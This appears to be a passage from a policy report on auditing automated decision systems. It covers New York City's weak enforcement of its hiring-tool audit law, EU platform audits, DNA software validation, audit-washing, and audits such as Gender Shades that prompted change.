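DLA Piper reports that the department hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. This was partly because the city had given the job to an agency without the right staff. Mayuga (2025), who then led the department, told the City Council in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* that the department was not expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. She described its policy as "education-first".

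The department told the Comptroller it saw no evidence of widespread violations. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to train staff, track complaints, check that employers renew their audits each year, and ask for demonstrations of tools. But it resisted advice to find out why so few people complained, to look for violations without waiting for complaints, and to investigate the potential violations fully. Timko and Schmidt say the department might still review some of them.

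This response is weak where it matters most, because the state auditors had already told the department where to look.

Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, while the Comptroller concluded that the department may enforce the law proactively but rarely does. Either way, the department needs no special powers to read the audits on employers' websites.

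### What changed in 2026

Mayor Zohran Mamdani took office in January 2026 and appointed Sam Levine, who had led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, to run the department. *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026), an April review by the law firm Gibson Dunn, describes early action on hidden fees, subscriptions and delivery workers' pay, but none on hiring-tool audits. The department can be forceful when it chooses, and it won more than $2.2 million in penalties against an employment agency that had charged job seekers illegal fees.

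WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that by November the department had more money and staff and a new research and analytics division. The law firm advised companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department asks about them. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that Levine's AI strategy emphasised enforcing existing laws. Local Law 144 would be an obvious one to start with.

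The city's newest AI laws mostly concern the government's own systems. In November 2025 the council created a public directory of those systems and an office to oversee them (New York City Council, *City Council Establishes New AI Oversight Office, Other AI Initiatives*, 2025). A later law, *Local Law No. 25* (New York City Council, 2026), orders a study of how algorithms affect city employees, including in hiring. Neither adds to what private employers must publish.

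The city's response to an earlier audit is a reason to be cautious about its promises. In 2023 the Comptroller criticised how city agencies managed their own AI. By April 2026 the city had only partly carried out the recommendations, according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance*. The city still had no complete list of its AI tools and no formal way for the public to raise concerns. The new oversight office was due by June, but two months later the city had announced little beyond six budgeted posts.

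### Audits of online platforms in the EU

The Digital Services Act avoids one of New York's problems because it is public which large platforms must be audited. Each platform sends its audit report to the European Commission, which can act against the platform. But the law gives little guidance on how much evidence an auditor needs.

In *Beyond the Checkbox*, Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) compared the first audit reports for YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, which came out in late 2024. They looked at three sets of rules: platforms must explain their recommendations and give users some control over them, must not profile children to target advertisements at them, and must not use sensitive personal data to target advertisements. They found that auditors used quite different methods to check the same rules, often without much technical depth.

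The auditors followed an international standard that grew out of financial auditing. They read documents, watched procedures, interviewed staff, asked third parties for confirmation, and repeated some of the company's checks. These methods work well for a process such as payment approval, which should change little from day to day. But a recommendation system responds to each user and changes constantly, so a document describing it may not match what people see.

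Researchers found, for example, that TikTok gave the explanation "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything. An auditor who checked only that each video had an explanation would have passed the platform.

Solarova and colleagues want auditors to simulate users and record what the platform does. To check the advertising rule, an auditor might create two accounts for imaginary 15-year-olds and have one watch running videos and the other cooking videos. If running shoes made up 30% of the first account's advertisements and 5% of the second's, the platform might be profiling children. The auditor would still have to rule out the possibility that the platform was only matching advertisements to the video on screen.

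The Commission's audit rules require evidence to be relevant, sufficient and reliable, but set no threshold for meeting those standards. The researchers accept that very rigid rules would fit some platforms poorly and go out of date. A sensible compromise is to require a few minimum tests and let auditors add their own.

### Audits of software that interprets DNA

A detailed standard can also fail. Crime laboratories use probabilistic genotyping software to analyse DNA samples, including mixtures of several people's DNA. The software calculates a likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1,000 means the DNA evidence is 1,000 times more probable if the suspect contributed to the sample than if an unknown person did. By March 2025, laboratories had used one such program, STRmix, in more than 690,000 cases worldwide.

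Before using the software on real cases, a laboratory tests it with its own equipment and staff. This testing is less independent than most audits of decision systems in use. It is mainly meant to find the range of samples for which the software works acceptably in that laboratory, such as mixtures of up to three people. A US standard from 2020, ASB 018, sets requirements for these tests.

Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026), in *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, compared five published test reports with the standard. They concluded that all five could count as meeting its formal requirements. They then worked out what the standard's developers had wanted to achieve and looked for where the tests fell short of that.

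They found gaps at every stage, from the choice of what to test to the final report. The developers wanted laboratories to test the whole process, including the analysts' choices, but the five laboratories mainly measured the software. The developers also wanted laboratories to restrict the software's use where it had failed, but the five laboratories avoided describing errors as failures and set no such limits. Their reports also left out details an outsider would need to check the claims.

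The study shows that a laboratory can comply with the standard without finding out when its software stops working. Five reports can't show how common these problems are, and the researchers studied only what laboratories wrote, not everything they did. The study also doesn't show that the software gave wrong answers in court.

Clear limits can lead courts to exclude evidence. In *U.S. v. Ortiz* and *U.S. v. Johnston*, federal courts excluded DNA results because the samples were outside the range the laboratories had tested. But in *U.S. v. Anderson*, the court counted compliance with standards, including the ASB's, in favour of admitting the evidence. Compliance deserves much less weight if the standards don't require a laboratory to set limits.

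### How a vague standard leads to audit-washing

Audit-washing means using a weak audit to make a faulty system look sound. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* compares it to "green-washing", in which a company claims environmental credit for trivial changes. An organisation can do this without lying if it chooses the easiest reading of a vague requirement, meets it, and announces that it complied.

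Jin and colleagues attribute part of the problem in the DNA standard to verbs such as "address" and "consider", because a laboratory can meet requirements worded this way with little or no testing. The table shows how similar wording might work for a benefits system.

| Vague requirement | What could satisfy it | A version that an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| "Consider" claimants who don't speak English | A paragraph saying that staff discussed them | Rewrite 100 claims in each of the three most common languages and report how many results change |
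| "Address" errors | A sentence calling the errors rare | Suspend automatic denials for any type of claim where more than 5% of sampled denials are wrong |
| Collect "sufficient" evidence | A policy document and an interview with a manager | Draw 300 cases from the full log and publish the error rate with its 95% range |

The numbers in the last column may be wrong for a particular agency, but people can see and dispute them. The organisations that will be audited should not be the only ones who set them. Jin and colleagues recommend including other affected people when writing a standard, because its users prefer flexibility. For DNA software, that could mean defence lawyers as well as laboratories.

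Privacy is an older example. Settlements with the US Federal Trade Commission have often required companies to get outside assessments of their privacy programmes. These assessments check a company against its own goals, which is an easier test than an independent standard. The German Marshall Fund cites research by Chris Hoofnagle on a Google assessment that suggested perfect compliance. During the same period, courts ruled against Google several times, and some of the rulings suggested it had broken federal wiretapping laws.

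A strong audit can also fail because nobody has to act on it. In 2018 Facebook commissioned a civil rights audit, and the final 89-page report in July 2020 sharply criticised its handling of hate speech and election misinformation. The company promised to adopt more of the auditors' proposals, but not all of them. Rashad Robinson, who led the campaign group Color of Change, said that unless Facebook acted on the recommendations, they would be "a road map without a vehicle". Facebook could take credit for commissioning the audit while choosing which findings to act on.

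### Audits that led to change

*Gender Shades*, the outside audit of face analysis by Buolamwini and Gebru, had quick results without any legal force. In February 2018 the researchers published how often software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ misjudged a person's sex from a photograph. All three companies released new versions within seven months. Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies.

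| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |

The audit probably pushed the three companies to improve. It named them, gave figures that a newspaper reader could understand, and let customers compare competitors. But the repeat test used the same faces, so some of the improvement may not carry over to other photographs. Nobody knows whether Kairos and Amazon had also improved since the first audit.

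Ending the use of a system took more pressure. In June 2020 IBM left the general face recognition business and Amazon stopped police from using its product for a year. Both companies acted during mass protests over the police killing of George Floyd, so it's hard to say how much the audits contributed.

In Europe, public bodies and courts have forced several changes. Rotterdam's audit office warned in 2021 that the city's welfare-fraud system could produce biased results, and the city suspended it that year. The timing probably helped, because the Dutch government had resigned that January over a scandal in which tax officials wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud.

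In February 2020 a court in The Hague ended the use of SyRI, the Dutch government's system for detecting welfare fraud, which it had refused to open to a technical audit. Campaign groups had sued, and the court ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because outsiders couldn't adequately verify how the system worked.

In all these cases, someone outside the audited organisation had power over it. Customers could buy from a competitor, elected councillors could embarrass the city's managers, and judges could order the government to stop. Facebook's civil rights auditors could use only publicity, which worked much less well. An auditor planning a report should find out early who has this kind of power and what evidence they would need. A court may want records of individual decisions, while a city council may want the number of families affected.

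### Whether a weak audit is worse than none

The German Marshall Fund warns that a poor audit is "at best meaningless" and may excuse the harm it was meant to prevent. The opposing view is that a law has to begin with imperfect audits, which create the records and skills needed for better ones.

A weak audit can help if people keep checking the systems that pass, but it can be worse than no audit if they relax. Suppose 20 of 100 hiring tools are seriously faulty, and a regulator's inspections would catch half of any faulty tools not already found. Without audits, the regulator finds ten. If a weak audit catches six and the regulator stops inspecting because every tool has been audited, only those six come to light. If the regulator still inspects the tools that passed, it finds seven of the remaining 14 faulty ones, for a total of 13.

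New York is closer to the third case, at least as the law is written. Publishing an audit doesn't give an employer immunity from discrimination law, and the city had no comparable inspections for the audits to replace. Wright and colleagues credit the law with creating work for auditors and making some information about hiring tools public. State auditors could find 17 potential problems only because employers had published information to check.

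The claim about skills has less support. Gerchick and colleagues found basic mistakes in many of the audits published during the law's first 16 months, and practice alone doesn't improve auditors if nobody corrects their mistakes. Wright and colleagues say that researchers can't tell whether the law has reduced discrimination, increased it or had no effect.

A weak mandatory audit is still worth having if it is public, it gives the organisation no legal protection, and a regulator rechecks a sample of audits. Without those conditions, critics are right to worry, especially if a judge or customer treats the word "audited" as proof. Legislators should also set a date for revising the standard, perhaps after two years, and publish the mistakes the regulator has found by then. In the meantime, an employer should say exactly what its auditor checked, such as selection rates by race and sex, instead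 of advertising its tool as "independently audited".
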